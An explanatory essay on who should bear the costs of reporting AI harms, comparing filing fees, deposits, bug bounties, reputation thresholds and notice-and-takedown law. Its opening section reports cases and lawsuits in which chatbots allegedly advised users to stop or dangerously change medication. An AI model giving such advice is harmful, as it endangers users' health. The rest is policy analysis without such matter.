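# Who should bear the cost of reporting AI harms, and what that cost does to reporting

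## What a report costs and who can be made to pay

The first people to notice harm from an AI system are often outsiders, like a user, a relative or a researcher testing the system. A report is a message from one of them to someone who can act on it, such as the company that runs the system, a regulator or a public database of AI failures. As of May 2026, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found mandatory reporting of AI incidents only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York, and those duties fall on companies.

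An outsider who reports is nearly always a volunteer, who gives up time and sometimes money, and who sometimes runs a legal risk. A report can also burden other people. The receiver, the body that must read the report and decide what to do, spends staff time checking it. The accused, the person or company whose content or system the report concerns, may be harmed if the report is false. Copyright law, software security and the courts divide these burdens differently, and AI companies have begun to borrow from them.

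### A parent's report

Suppose a parent looks through a teenager's chat history and finds that a chatbot has recommended stopping a prescribed drug at once, without seeing a doctor. The teenager has not acted on the advice yet, and the parent wants the company to fix the chatbot. In AI reporting, the bad advice is called a flaw, meaning a behaviour that breaks a safety, security or other policy. If the teenager followed it and fell ill, that would be an incident, meaning an event in which harm has already happened.

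The case is invented, but it resembles real complaints and lawsuits. In March 2025 a mother in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his medication during a delusional breakdown. Gizmodo obtained her complaint through a public records request and published it in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, but could not verify it. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, are suing ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over a fatal drug combination that they say the chatbot recommended, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*. Another lawsuit concerns Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy. She died after cutting her anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams towards zero with ChatGPT's help, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her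 medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

### Seven costs

Somebody first has to find the harm. Sam Nelson's mother says in 3 News Now's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice* that she knew he used ChatGPT for schoolwork but never imagined it as a source of medical advice. Bowen Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, and a worried relative would have had to read that many to keep up. A parent must also recognize that the advice is dangerous and that it came from the chatbot rather than from the teenager.

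Documenting the harm comes next. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, yet most forms ask only for the model's name. A parent may not know the rest. A chatbot's answers also vary, so one screenshot is weak evidence of how often the bad advice appears. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that reports about a system's output measure that frequency, which would require the parent to ask the chatbot the same question many times.

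Filing a report is a separate burden. The mother in Utah had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a number to call. Feedback menus inside AI products do not always offer a category for harm, according to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), and some products keep the "Report" option separate from other feedback. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared had between 7 and 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. A reporter whose finding affects several companies usually has to file with each of them. Some of the 20 users of AI companions interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) had tried to report harm and were blamed or ignored. One had sent OpenAI a formal disability-rights complaint and heard nothing for more than a month.

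A reporter's legal risk depends heavily on what they do. A parent who copies a conversation runs little risk. A parent who writes a script to repeat the question 500 times may break terms of service that forbid "automatic data collection". Longpre and Appel warn that such clauses can deter people from looking for flaws at all. The risk is much greater with sexual images of children, because just possessing the evidence can be a crime.

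The fifth cost, sorting, falls on the receiver, who must read, reproduce, rank and reject reports. Security people call this triage. Some of the best figures come from Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that each security report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. The valid rate, the share of reports that hold up when checked, was then about 5%, so the team spent at least 30 hours on sorting for every genuine vulnerability. Better reports have not removed this work. A year later curl was getting more than one a day, most of them detailed and of much higher quality, and in *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described spending almost all his days on them.

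A report can also harm an accused party who did nothing wrong. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) about an 86-year-old woman who received a copyright notice and a demand for money over a zombie game she did not remember downloading. In the parent's case, the accused is the chatbot's maker. Perhaps the teenager had asked for a scene in a story, and the parent mistook the reply for real advice. If the company then made the chatbot refuse every question about medication, users who had been getting sound answers would lose them. Some of the companion users had similar complaints about filters that interrupted harmless conversations, including one about female sexual health.

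The last cost is the harm to others when nobody makes a true report. The same advice may reach another teenager the next day, perhaps through another company's product, since flaws in one general-purpose system often exist in similar ones. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer.

### Moving a cost changes who files

Each of these costs can shift between the reporter, the receiver, the accused and the public. A company can do some of the work of finding harms by monitoring its own chatbot, and most of the documenting by automatically attaching the conversation and model version to a report. A promise not to sue takes legal risk off the reporter, while a filing fee moves some of the cost of sorting reports back to them. A penalty for false reports can make the reporter answer for the harm to the accused, and public money can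 pay for almost any of these costs. Shifting a cost sometimes reduces the total, as when one form replaces six, but often it doesn't. Reporters told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms and receivers wanted detail, and someone has to ask later for whatever the form leaves out.

Small changes in how easy it is to report can affect how many people do. In *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023), the British communications regulator Ofcom randomly assigned adults to different versions of a mock video-sharing site and had them browse six clips, half of them potentially harmful. When the reporting option was behind a three-dot menu, 2% of participants reported anything. A visible flag on the main bar raised that to 6%, and adding a prompt to report when people disliked or commented on a clip raised it to 22%. The reports did not become less accurate. Ofcom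 cautions that people in an experiment may report because they feel they should, and it did not test whether the effect lasts, so the gain on a real site could be much smaller. Even so, many participants had apparently seen something worth reporting but were put off by the effort of a click or two.

People who report harm also differ from those who don't. *Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025), by the online-safety organisation Internet Matters, surveyed 1,000 British children and 2,000 parents. It found that 71% of the children had met harm on an app or platform, and 36% of those had reported it. The reporting rate was 54% among vulnerable children, such as those with special educational needs, and 33% among the rest. Too many steps put off 35% of children, and 31% did not understand the reporting categories. The survey covered social media and games. Harm from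 a chatbot may be even harder to report, because there is often no offending user to identify.

### Two errors

A system for handling reports can fail by acting on an invalid report, one that does not hold up when checked, or by missing a true one because the receiver loses it, rejects it or never gets it. Receivers learn of the first error because the accused complains, but they have no record of a true report that nobody files.

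A company's valid rate, the share of reports that are valid, can rise even as it loses valid reports. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 parents find dangerous medication advice. With a short form, 30 of them report it and 70 other people send invalid reports, so the valid rate is 30%. The company then lengthens the form, and only 10 of the parents complete it, along with 10 people sending invalid reports. The valid rate rises to 50% and the company has four fifths fewer reports to sort, so its statistics look better. But it no longer hears from 20 parents with valid reports, in addition to the 70 who never reported.

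Actual counts are just as hard to interpret. Gizmodo asked the FTC for a year of complaints about ChatGPT and received 93, when the product had about 700 million weekly users. That is one complaint for every 7.5 million users. All the major AI companies together accounted for about 200 complaints in the agency's database, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. Harm might be very rare, but it is at least as likely that few people think of writing to the FTC about a chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on people's willingness to report as well as the scale of use and the rate of harm, and they describe six filters between an event and a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and pass it on. The case must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within its scope. If half of the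 cases reaching each filter got through, one in 64 would end up in the database.

One test case shows how far off incident counts can be. Researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news stories, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted 2 such conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nine of the twelve matching entries for 2025 were individual cases or safety tests, so the thousands came from the other three, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Children's experiences are especially hard to capture. None of the 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of AI harms to children, includes a child's own account, and slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

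An invalid report is abusive if its filer knows it is wrong or does not care, and only abusive reports should be called "frivolous". The parent who mistakes a story for advice has filed an invalid report in good faith, while a competitor who forges the conversation has filed an abusive one. The two can take equally long to check. In 2025 Stenberg thought that many people sending curl worthless AI-written reports sincerely believed they were helping, but by January 2026 he had begun to sense bad faith in a lot of them. The proportion of abusive reports matters because the threat of punishment deters people who know they are lying. It does little to deter someone who is mistaken and certain, and it may well silence a parent who is right but unsure.

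### Five arrangements

A filing fee is money the reporter pays for every report and does not get back. Court fees are the closest working example. The receiver returns a deposit if it upholds the report, and a penalty is a sanction imposed afterwards for a false report.

Under the American notice-and-takedown rule for online copyright, a host such as a video site keeps its protection from liability for what users post only if it removes material after a proper notice. Canada's notice-and-notice rule, in force since January 2015, requires the internet provider to pass the complaint to the accused user but not to remove anything, as Mondaq's *Canada's notice and notice copyright regime in force* explains. The provider must also keep records that could identify the user in a later lawsuit, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Will notice and notice survive*. The user does not have to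 reply, and ISED's *Notices to Canadian Internet subscribers*, the government's guidance, tells recipients that a notice does not necessarily mean they infringed.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Curl's bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities before Stenberg closed it in January 2026. Two months later OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, mainly for reports of hijacked AI agents, leaks of company information and abuse of accounts. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix, so the parent might or might not qualify.

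Longpre and Appel's proposals for AI flaw disclosure combine a standard report form, a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company or agency, and a research safe harbor. The safe harbor would be a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution or account bans. Copyright lawyers use the same term for the protection that a host keeps by acting on notices. "Host's liability shield" is a clearer name for that protection, since it covers the company receiving reports but not the person who sends them.

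The table shows who bears the costs under each arrangement. It has no column for the loss when true reports go unfiled, because the public bears that loss under all five.

| Arrangement | Finding, documenting and filing | Reporter's legal exposure | Sorting | Loss to an innocent accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing fee | Reporter, plus the fee | Reporter | Receiver, less any fee income | Accused |
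| Notice-and-takedown | Reporter | Reporter | Host | Accused user, whose material comes down |
| Notice-and-notice | Reporter | Reporter | Provider forwards; the accused must judge the claim | Accused user, whose material stays up |
| Bug bounty | Reporter, repaid if the report is valid | Reporter, outside the programme's rules | Receiver | Receiver, which is also the accused |
| AI flaw disclosure | Reporter, once, on a shared form | Developer, which gives up the right to sue | Coordination centre and developers | Developer |

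Behind the arrangements stand five views of who ought to pay:

- The reporter should pay something, because a price makes people check before they file.
- Reporting should be free and the receiver should have to act, because the receiver runs the service and can stop the harm.
- The receiver should only pass the complaint on, because it is badly placed to judge who is right.
- The receiver should pay the reporter, because finding flaws is work that benefits the receiver.
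- The law and a shared reporting system should carry much of the load, because honest reporters face legal risk and many separate forms.

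## The case for charging the person who reports

Until recently, anyone who wanted to send a company a believable report of a security flaw had to understand the program well enough to describe what was wrong with it. That effort kept most guesswork away, but language models have removed much of it. Bitdefender, a security company, says an amateur may need only seconds to generate a false report, while an engineer can spend hours setting up a test for a flaw that may not exist. Engineers can't dismiss such reports at a glance, because they can contain correct code and name real functions.

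In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee writes that reports across the industry more than doubled after more capable models and tools came out in February 2026. Lee runs operations at HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounties for other organisations, and says that reports rose more at programmes open to anyone than at private ones. Elastic, a software company, used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, but the number climbed sharply in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close as inapplicable or merely informative.

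The argument for a charge is that the reporter decides whether to file but somebody else pays for the checking, so a person with a weak claim has little reason to hold back. The reporter can often test the claim with less effort than the receiver can, before sending it. If filing costs money, people will do more of that testing themselves, and those unwilling to do it will not file. Stenberg, curl's founder, had reached much the same view by May 2025, writing in a post that Willison (2025) republished that the curl team would charge the senders of worthless AI-written reports if it could.

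Free filing also makes honest reporters wait longer. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, says one effect of the flood is that legitimate findings take longer to check. Some receivers have ended or restricted their bounties. Curl ended its bounty, and *Google stopped paying for tails* (Martin, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty, blaming automated submissions that were mostly invalid. Someone with a real flaw to report might rather pay $30 for a prompt answer than fill in a free form that nobody has time to read.

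### Who files at what price

The effect of a charge depends on what each person expects to get from filing. Call the chance of success *p*, the gain from success *G* and the effort of filing *e*, with the gain and the effort both in dollars. Filing is worthwhile when

*pG* − *e* > 0

so the lowest chance at which anyone bothers is *e*/*G*. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000. If a report takes $50 worth of effort, only people with a better than 5% chance gain by filing. If a language model cuts the effort to $1, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. A receiver who got only reports of that quality would have to sort 1,000 of them to find one valid flaw. At the 1.5 to 12 hours that curl's team spent on each report, that would take 1,500 to 12,000 hours.

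With a filing fee *f*, a person reports only if *pG* − *e* > *f*. In the example, a $49 fee would exactly offset the effort that AI removed. A reporter loses a deposit *D* only with probability 1 − *p*, so the condition becomes *pG* − *e* > (1 − *p*)*D*. A person would therefore pay a fee of up to *pG* − *e* or a deposit of up to (*pG* − *e*)/(1 − *p*). These limits assume that people care only about the average result. Someone who hates losing money would accept only a smaller fee or deposit.

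This example uses four invented filers. A security researcher spends $200 worth of effort and has a 70% chance of winning the $1,000. A speculator spends $1 of effort pasting AI output into the form and has a 3% chance of the same reward. A rival firm also spends $1 of effort, filing a false complaint about a competitor's chatbot, and has a 50% chance of a result worth $500. The parent reporting the chatbot's medication advice spends $15 of effort and gets no reward, but values being heard at $20 whatever the company decides. The company has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting the parent's report.

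| Filer | Chance of success | Gain | Effort | Highest filing fee | Highest deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 70% | $1,000 | $200 | $500 | about $1,667 |
| Speculator | 3% | $1,000 | $1 | $29 | $30 |
| Rival firm | 50% | $500 | $1 | $249 | $498 |
| Parent | 70% | $20, whatever the verdict | $15 | $5 | $17 |

In a bounty where only the researcher and the speculator file, a $30 charge works well. It is just enough to deter the speculator, and the researcher still comes out far ahead. In an open channel for complaints about a chatbot, the same charge turns away the parent, while the rival pays it and files. A charge screens people by how much they stand to gain. That is a fair guide to whether they are right in a bounty, where the receiver pays only for valid reports, but a poor one in a complaints channel, because most of the benefit of the parent's report goes to other families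 and the parent weighs only their own $20.

A deposit is better than a fee at separating the researcher from the speculator. The highest fee the researcher would pay is 17 times the speculator's limit, while the highest deposit they would put down is 56 times the speculator's. Deposits also become easier for honest people to accept as the receiver gets better at checking reports. If the company cut its rate of wrongful rejections from 30% to 15%, the highest deposit the parent would accept would rise from $17 to $33, enough to cover a $30 charge. The highest fee the parent would accept would stay at $5, however careful the company became.

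Better checking would also help with the rival, whom small charges barely deter. If the rival had a 50% chance of success, the company would need a fee of about $249 to stop the complaint, roughly fifty times what the parent would pay. If the company caught most false complaints and the rival's chance fell to 5%, the complaint would be worth only $24 to the rival, and a $30 fee would be enough. Copyright law mostly relies on a penalty afterwards to deter this kind of filer.

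### Fees and deposits in use

The clearest working examples come from cryptocurrency, where reporters already have digital wallets and some bounties are very large. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, requires a reporter to "burn", or permanently destroy, a small amount of ether, the network's currency, before it will accept a bug report. The foundation describes the burn as an anti-spam measure and does not refund it, even for valid reports.

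The Ethereum Foundation asks reporters for more than money. Anyone who claims a flaw in the network's software must demonstrate it from start to finish, either in a standard reproducible test or on a small private copy of the network. The foundation discards reports without such a demonstration and sends no reply. It has published these rules in a format for AI agents, with a checklist for an agent to work through before it confirms a bug. Even with these requirements, the foundation still has a queue, and it warns on its submission form that replies will probably take several days because of a large increase in reports.

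Jump Crypto, a trading and software company, went further in October 2026. Anyone who reports a bug in Firedancer, its software for running the Solana blockchain, must now burn 1 SOL, worth about $100, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費* (吳, 2026). Reporters lose the money even when their report is a duplicate. Jump also limited reports to 3,000 characters to keep out long AI-written text. Ishan Bhatt, a researcher at the company, said that AI had made bugs easy to find, but judging the reports still took a lot of work.

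The fee followed a public contest to find bugs in Firedancer, which ran from 9 April to 9 May. The contest drew 809 reports from 162 people and turned up 127 distinct issues. The queue of unprocessed reports peaked at 299, and 吳 writes that Jump's engineers spent so much time on invalid reports that fixes for important bugs fell behind. Nearly half of the valid reports were duplicates, which implies roughly 250 valid reports, or about 30% of the total. The reports overwhelmed the team even though this rate was much higher than curl's 5%.

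The contest terms in Immunefi's *Audit Comp* (2026) already required a runnable demonstration of the bug with every report and an identity check before anyone could collect a reward. The prize pool was up to $1 million. These safeguards alone did not prevent the flood of reports, which is a decent argument for charging money. But some of the flood came from the contest's own rules. Duplicate reports could earn a share of the pool until Jump had fixed the bug, which gave people a reason to report something that others had probably already found.

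If the fee had applied to the contest, its 162 participants would have burned about $81,000 in total. Whether $100 deters a speculator depends on the prize. With a $1,000 reward, it deters anyone with less than about a 10% chance of winning. But Jump offered up to $300,000 for a critical flaw in Solana's new voting system, and a one-in-3,000 chance of winning that is enough to justify the fee. The arrangement was only about five weeks old at the start of December. Jump introduced the fee, the length limit, a new submission platform and temporarily higher rewards at the same time, so even a clear fall in the number of reports would not show which change caused it.

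A burned fee deters people, but the receiver still bears the full cost of having an engineer read each report, which is more than the fee. If skilled staff cost $100 an hour, curl's time on each report would cost between $150 and $1,200. A fee that covered the higher figure would drive away the researcher in the table, whose limit is $500.

Burning the fee has one advantage over giving it to the receiver, because nobody then profits from rejecting a report. Bram Cohen, who invented the file-sharing system BitTorrent, has argued for charges of around $100. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, he also warns that scammers could set up bounties for fake projects full of security holes, keep the fees and refuse to pay any rewards. Even a less dishonest receiver that keeps the fees has a small reason to reject a borderline report.

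Several bounty platforms use deposits instead, and they differ in when the reporter loses the money:

- A reporter on Code4rena, which specialises in blockchain code, puts down 25 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit. Code4rena's *Bounties* promises a refund if the report is valid or the project accepts the problem but decides not to fix it. The platform keeps the deposit if the report is invalid, whether or not the mistake was honest.
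- HackenProof calls its charge a submission fee, but outside its audits it works as a deposit. The owner of each programme sets the amount, and the reporter gets it back if the programme pays a bounty or the report duplicates a valid one.
- According to Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, a reporter loses the deposit only for spam, low-effort work or abuse of the system. Someone whose serious report turns out to be wrong gets the money back.

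Cantina's rule is close to Cohen's proposal to refund anyone who made an earnest attempt. Under such a rule, the parent would lose the deposit only if the receiver took the report for spam. If that happened one time in 50, the most the parent would be willing to put down would rise from $17 to $250. A speculator whom the receiver caught nine times in ten would put down no more than $32. A $50 deposit would then stop the speculator and keep the parent, which no single charge in the table can do.

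The drawback is that the receiver must now judge how hard somebody tried as well as whether they were right. Cohen concedes that a flat fee may be necessary if this causes too much arguing. The receiver could also misjudge ordinary people. Cantina puts AI-generated reports in the same category as spam, and a parent who asked a chatbot to tidy the wording of a complaint might look much like a speculator.

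### Charges that people pay in effort, identity and reputation

Most receivers do not charge a fee, but many have made filing more demanding in other ways, some of which separate valid reports from invalid ones better than a fee would.

The most selective burden on reporters is a demand for proof. Apple asks for numbered steps that reproduce the problem, together with a working attack or a reliable demonstration. For some kinds of flaw, it has hidden markers called Target Flags inside its systems. A researcher can capture one only by breaking through the protection around it, so Apple's staff can confirm the report quickly. A fee is the same for everyone, but capturing a flag takes little extra work for someone who has already broken in, and someone without a real flaw can't do it. *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, now pays only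 for reports with a simple test case that its staff can reproduce. Mozilla gives much lower priority to reports without credible evidence.

Harm from a chatbot rarely comes with that kind of proof, because a chatbot's answers vary. Even if the company attached its record of the conversation to the parent's report, the record would show only that the exchange took place, not that the advice was wrong or common.

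A cap limits how many reports one person can have open. Apple introduced a cap and a 30-day wait in June 2026, and researchers can apply for a larger allowance, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Bugcrowd limits only people whose earlier reports were mostly poor. A cap makes prolific reporters choose their best findings and doesn't burden a first-time reporter such as the parent, but it doesn't stop a thousand people from each sending one bad report.

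A cap on open reports burdens the people who find the most flaws. Bynario, a Milan security company with a team of seven, used AI to identify more than 50 potential flaws in Apple's Mac software within three weeks and reached Apple's limit. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) recounts that one flaw, in the screen-sharing feature, could expose protected data under an older password setting. The cap at first prevented Bynario from reporting it. Apple later contacted the company, investigated, and credited its founder and two other researchers in a security update. That good outcome depended on Apple returning to a report its own system had blocked.

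Apple's rules allow it to stop processing a person's reports for 180 days if they keep sending ineligible ones, and to remove them permanently after more than two such pauses. During a pause, Apple will still process a report that captures the relevant flag. A person with a bad record can therefore still have a report considered if the evidence is good, which a plain cap does not allow.

Bans and caps work only if people cannot escape them by opening new accounts. Bugcrowd's staff had seen large numbers of poor reports from new or rotating accounts, and they suspected that some people were using the platform's verdicts to train AI systems. The company now checks the identity of anyone who files with a paid programme it manages, limits poor performers and bans accounts that send ten or more invalid reports. HackerOne requires an identity check before any paid bounty report and repeats it every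 year. The companies receiving the reports cannot see whether a reporter has been verified, so reporters need not reveal their names to them.

The identity check takes most adults a few minutes, but some people cannot pass it. HackerOne's *ID Verification* explains that reporters must be at least 18 and hold a physical document that its contractor supports, with no exceptions for other documents. People under 18 have to ask for a different route. HackerOne and Bugcrowd require no check for their unpaid disclosure programmes, which is sensible because the reward attracts speculators. Copying the paid programmes' rules into a channel for AI harms would be a mistake, since the person with the evidence may be a teenager.

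Reputation thresholds go further and depend on what a person has filed before. HackerOne gives each reporter a score, called Signal, for the quality of their past reports. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript code, received more than 30 reports in the month to 15 January 2026 and began to require a score of at least 1.0. At first, newcomers could still send a few reports. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), the project closed that route on 19 February and now asks newcomers to contact its security team through a chat service instead.

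Elsewhere a newcomer usually gets a few trial reports. HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions* sets the number at three, after which the person may have to wait up to 90 days. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* says these trials are shared across all programmes whose thresholds the person does not meet. Three mistaken reports to some companies could therefore keep someone from reporting a real flaw to a different one.

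GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, combines a threshold with an invitation-only tier. Researchers qualify for the tier with one critical finding, two high ones, four medium ones or seven low ones. They earn $30,000 or more there for a critical flaw, compared with $10,000 in the public programme, and $1,000 for a minor one, compared with $250. GitHub says newcomers can make up to four initial submissions to the public programme.

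The company paid for the new tier partly by lowering everyone else's rewards. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) calculates that public payouts fell by at least half at every severity level. Cutting rewards works less well than charging a fee, though it looks gentler. If the reward in the earlier example is halved to $500, the researcher's expected profit drops from $500 to $150, while the speculator's drops from $29 to $14. The speculator still files because filing takes almost no effort. A $30 fee would have stopped the speculator and cost the researcher only $30.

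### Duplicates, poor reporters and reports without a reward

Charging for duplicates is the hardest part of Jump's policy to defend. A reporter cannot know whether someone else has already found a flaw, and Lee notes that duplicates have become more common because many people run the same AI tools over the same public code. If half of the researcher's valid reports turn out to be duplicates and earn nothing, the chance of a reward falls to 35%, and the highest fee the researcher would pay falls from $500 to $150. The researcher would put down a deposit of up to $500 if the platform refunds deposits on duplicates, as HackenProof does, but only up to about $231 if it keeps them.

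Duplicate reports are much more useful for AI harms than for software bugs. A software maker learns little from a second report of the same bug, because the bug is either there or it isn't. If ten parents report the same advice about medication, the company gets a rough idea of how often its chatbot gives that advice. A fee on duplicates would discourage people from supplying that evidence.

A $100 fee may be trivial for an established security company but a serious loss for a student or a researcher in a poor country. The dollar figures in the model don't reflect this, because two people with equally good evidence can have very different limits on what they will pay. Receivers could waive the fee for people on low incomes, as courts do, but applicants would then have to prove their poverty to a stranger, and receivers would have a second set of claims to check.

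A simpler waiver would be to make each person's first few reports free and charge for the rest. HackerOne's trial reports work in roughly this way, but without money. The parent would pay nothing, while the speculator who sends hundreds of reports would soon have to pay. The scheme would need a way to recognise repeat reporters, and it would not stop a rival, who may need only one complaint.

The objection about rewards matters most for AI. Raising the reward along with the fee can leave honest researchers better off. Until 20 November, Jump paid twice its usual bounty for valid Firedancer bugs. If the reward in the table rose from $1,000 to $2,000, the researcher's expected profit after a $100 fee would be $1,100, up from $500 under the old terms. The speculator's report would be worth $59 before the fee, so the speculator would not submit it.

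The parent has no reward to double. A company could create one by paying, say, $50 for each upheld complaint. The parent's report would then be worth $40 before any charge, enough to justify a $30 fee, while a speculator with a 3% chance of $50 would have almost nothing to gain. But the parent would have to pay $30 to a company that has not yet believed them, in the hope of getting it back. Many people probably wouldn't, even if the expected return justified it. In Ofcom's experiment, placing the reporting option behind a menu put most people off, and a payment form is a bigger obstacle than a menu.

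The case for charging is also weaker where most reports are good, which was increasingly true of curl by 2026. A deposit does little to help a team overwhelmed by valid reports, since nearly everyone who files gets it back. A fee would reduce the number of reports, but partly by turning away people who had found real problems.

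## The case for free reports and a duty to act on them

People who oppose charging for reports argue that someone like the parent has already done enough. The parent did not design the chatbot, earns nothing from it and has spent an evening documenting a problem mostly for the benefit of other families. The company earns money from the chatbot, can change it and can spread the cost of reading complaints over all its users. If ChatGPT drew a million reports a year and each cost $150 to sort, the low end of the estimate for curl, the total would be $150 million, or about 21 cents for each of its roughly 700 million weekly users in 2025. That is far less than a $30 charge to the parent. The argument is weaker for curl, which charges its users nothing.

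Supporters also argue that companies have more reason to fix flaws if they, rather than reporters, pay for sorting reports. Legal scholars call the party that can prevent a loss at the least expense the "cheapest cost avoider", and many argue that this party should bear the loss because it will then try to prevent it. A company that pays for sorting saves money by fixing a flaw that would otherwise bring in a thousand complaints. Free filing is also safer where there is no reward to attract speculators.

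But a company can also save money by ignoring the free reports it receives. The companion user sent OpenAI a formal complaint for free and heard nothing for more than a month. Supporters of free filing therefore usually want the law to require recipients to act on reports.

### How notice-and-takedown works

The best-known system of this kind is section 512 of American copyright law, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes it as a compromise between copyright owners, who feared mass copying online, and technology companies, which feared lawsuits over what their users did. The law shielded hosts from liability if they cooperated with copyright owners.

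The owner has to find the infringing copy, because a host has no duty to search for it. The owner then sends a notice to an agent whom the host has registered with the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, a valid notice must contain, in substance:

- the signature of the copyright owner or someone authorised to act for them
- the name of the copyrighted work
- the material that the owner wants removed, with enough information for the host to find it
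- contact details
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the owner, the owner's agent or the law has not authorised the use
- a statement that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender is authorised to act for the owner.

The perjury penalty applies only to the sender's claim to act for the copyright owner. An agent who represents a film studio but carelessly reports someone's holiday video as infringing has not committed perjury. Filing is also cheap. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that owners can send a notice without a lawyer or a registered copyright, and it provides a sample to fill in.

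Once a valid notice arrives, the host must remove the material "expeditiously" to keep its protection from liability. The law sets no number of days, though the Copyright Office expects large hosts to move faster than small ones. The host must also promptly tell the user who posted the material, and that user can accept the removal or send a counter-notice. A counter-notice must include the user's name, address and telephone number, their consent to face a lawsuit in federal court, and a statement, under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith the removal resulted from a mistake or misidentification.

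The host forwards the counter-notice to the person who complained. It must then restore the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant first tells the host that they have sued the user.

Hosts must also have and reasonably apply a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances". Section 512 has no matching rule against people who repeatedly send false notices, but anyone who knowingly misrepresents an important fact in a notice or counter-notice is liable under it for the resulting damages and legal costs.

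| Step | Who pays | What they pay |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the copy and sending a notice | Copyright owner | Time or software, but no fee |
| Removing the material and telling the user | Host | Staff time, or very little if software does it |
| Losing the material | Accused user | Audience and income, even if the notice is wrong |
| Sending a counter-notice | Accused user | Time, privacy and a greater risk of a lawsuit |
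| Waiting for the host to restore the material | Accused user | Two to three weeks offline |
| Going to court | Copyright owner and accused user | Legal fees |

### Why hosts remove first

The Copyright Office stresses that a host never has to comply with a notice, but a host that refuses loses its legal protection for that material and may have to defend itself in court. A court can award statutory damages without proof of financial loss, from $750 to $30,000 for each work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

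Removing material carries almost no legal risk for a host. If a host removes material in good faith, Section 512 protects it from the user's claims, even if the material turns out to be lawful, as long as the host follows the steps for notifying the user and restoring the material. Restoring material after a counter-notice doesn't make a host liable for infringement either, so the host can process every dispute without working out who is right.

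Suppose a host earns $2 from keeping a video online, and ignoring a valid notice leads to a $30,000 judgment one time in 100, an expected cost of $300. If the notice has a chance *v* of being valid, leaving the video up has an expected cost of $300 × *v*, which exceeds $2 once *v* is above about one in 150. The host would therefore remove the video even if it thought the notice was 99% likely to be wrong. Checking the notice wouldn't be worthwhile either, since two minutes of a $100-an-hour employee's time costs more than the video earns. Real hosts also care about keeping their users, and a popular creator's video may be worth far more than $2, but for ordinary users' videos, removal is still cheaper.

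### Whether counter-notices protect the accused

The obvious objection is that a false notice takes only a few minutes to send, while an innocent user loses the material before anyone has examined the claim. Defenders of section 512 reply that the user can send a counter-notice and get the material back without a lawyer, and that a complainant who wants to keep it offline then has to go to court and prove the case.

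That is a reasonable answer for a business with a valuable video and someone to handle legal letters, but it is less convincing for an amateur. The user must swear to their belief about the dispute itself, while the complainant swears only to being authorised. The user must also give their home address to someone who may be hostile and agree in advance to a lawsuit in which damages could reach tens of thousands of dollars. Many people who are in the right won't do all this for a clip worth $20. Even a successful counter-notice brings the material back too late if it was about an event that week.

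The penalty for misrepresentation has a similar gap, because it applies only to people who knew their claim was false. The agent who carelessly reported the holiday video owes nothing. The law therefore punishes some abusive reports and leaves the accused to bear the cost of the other invalid ones.

### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

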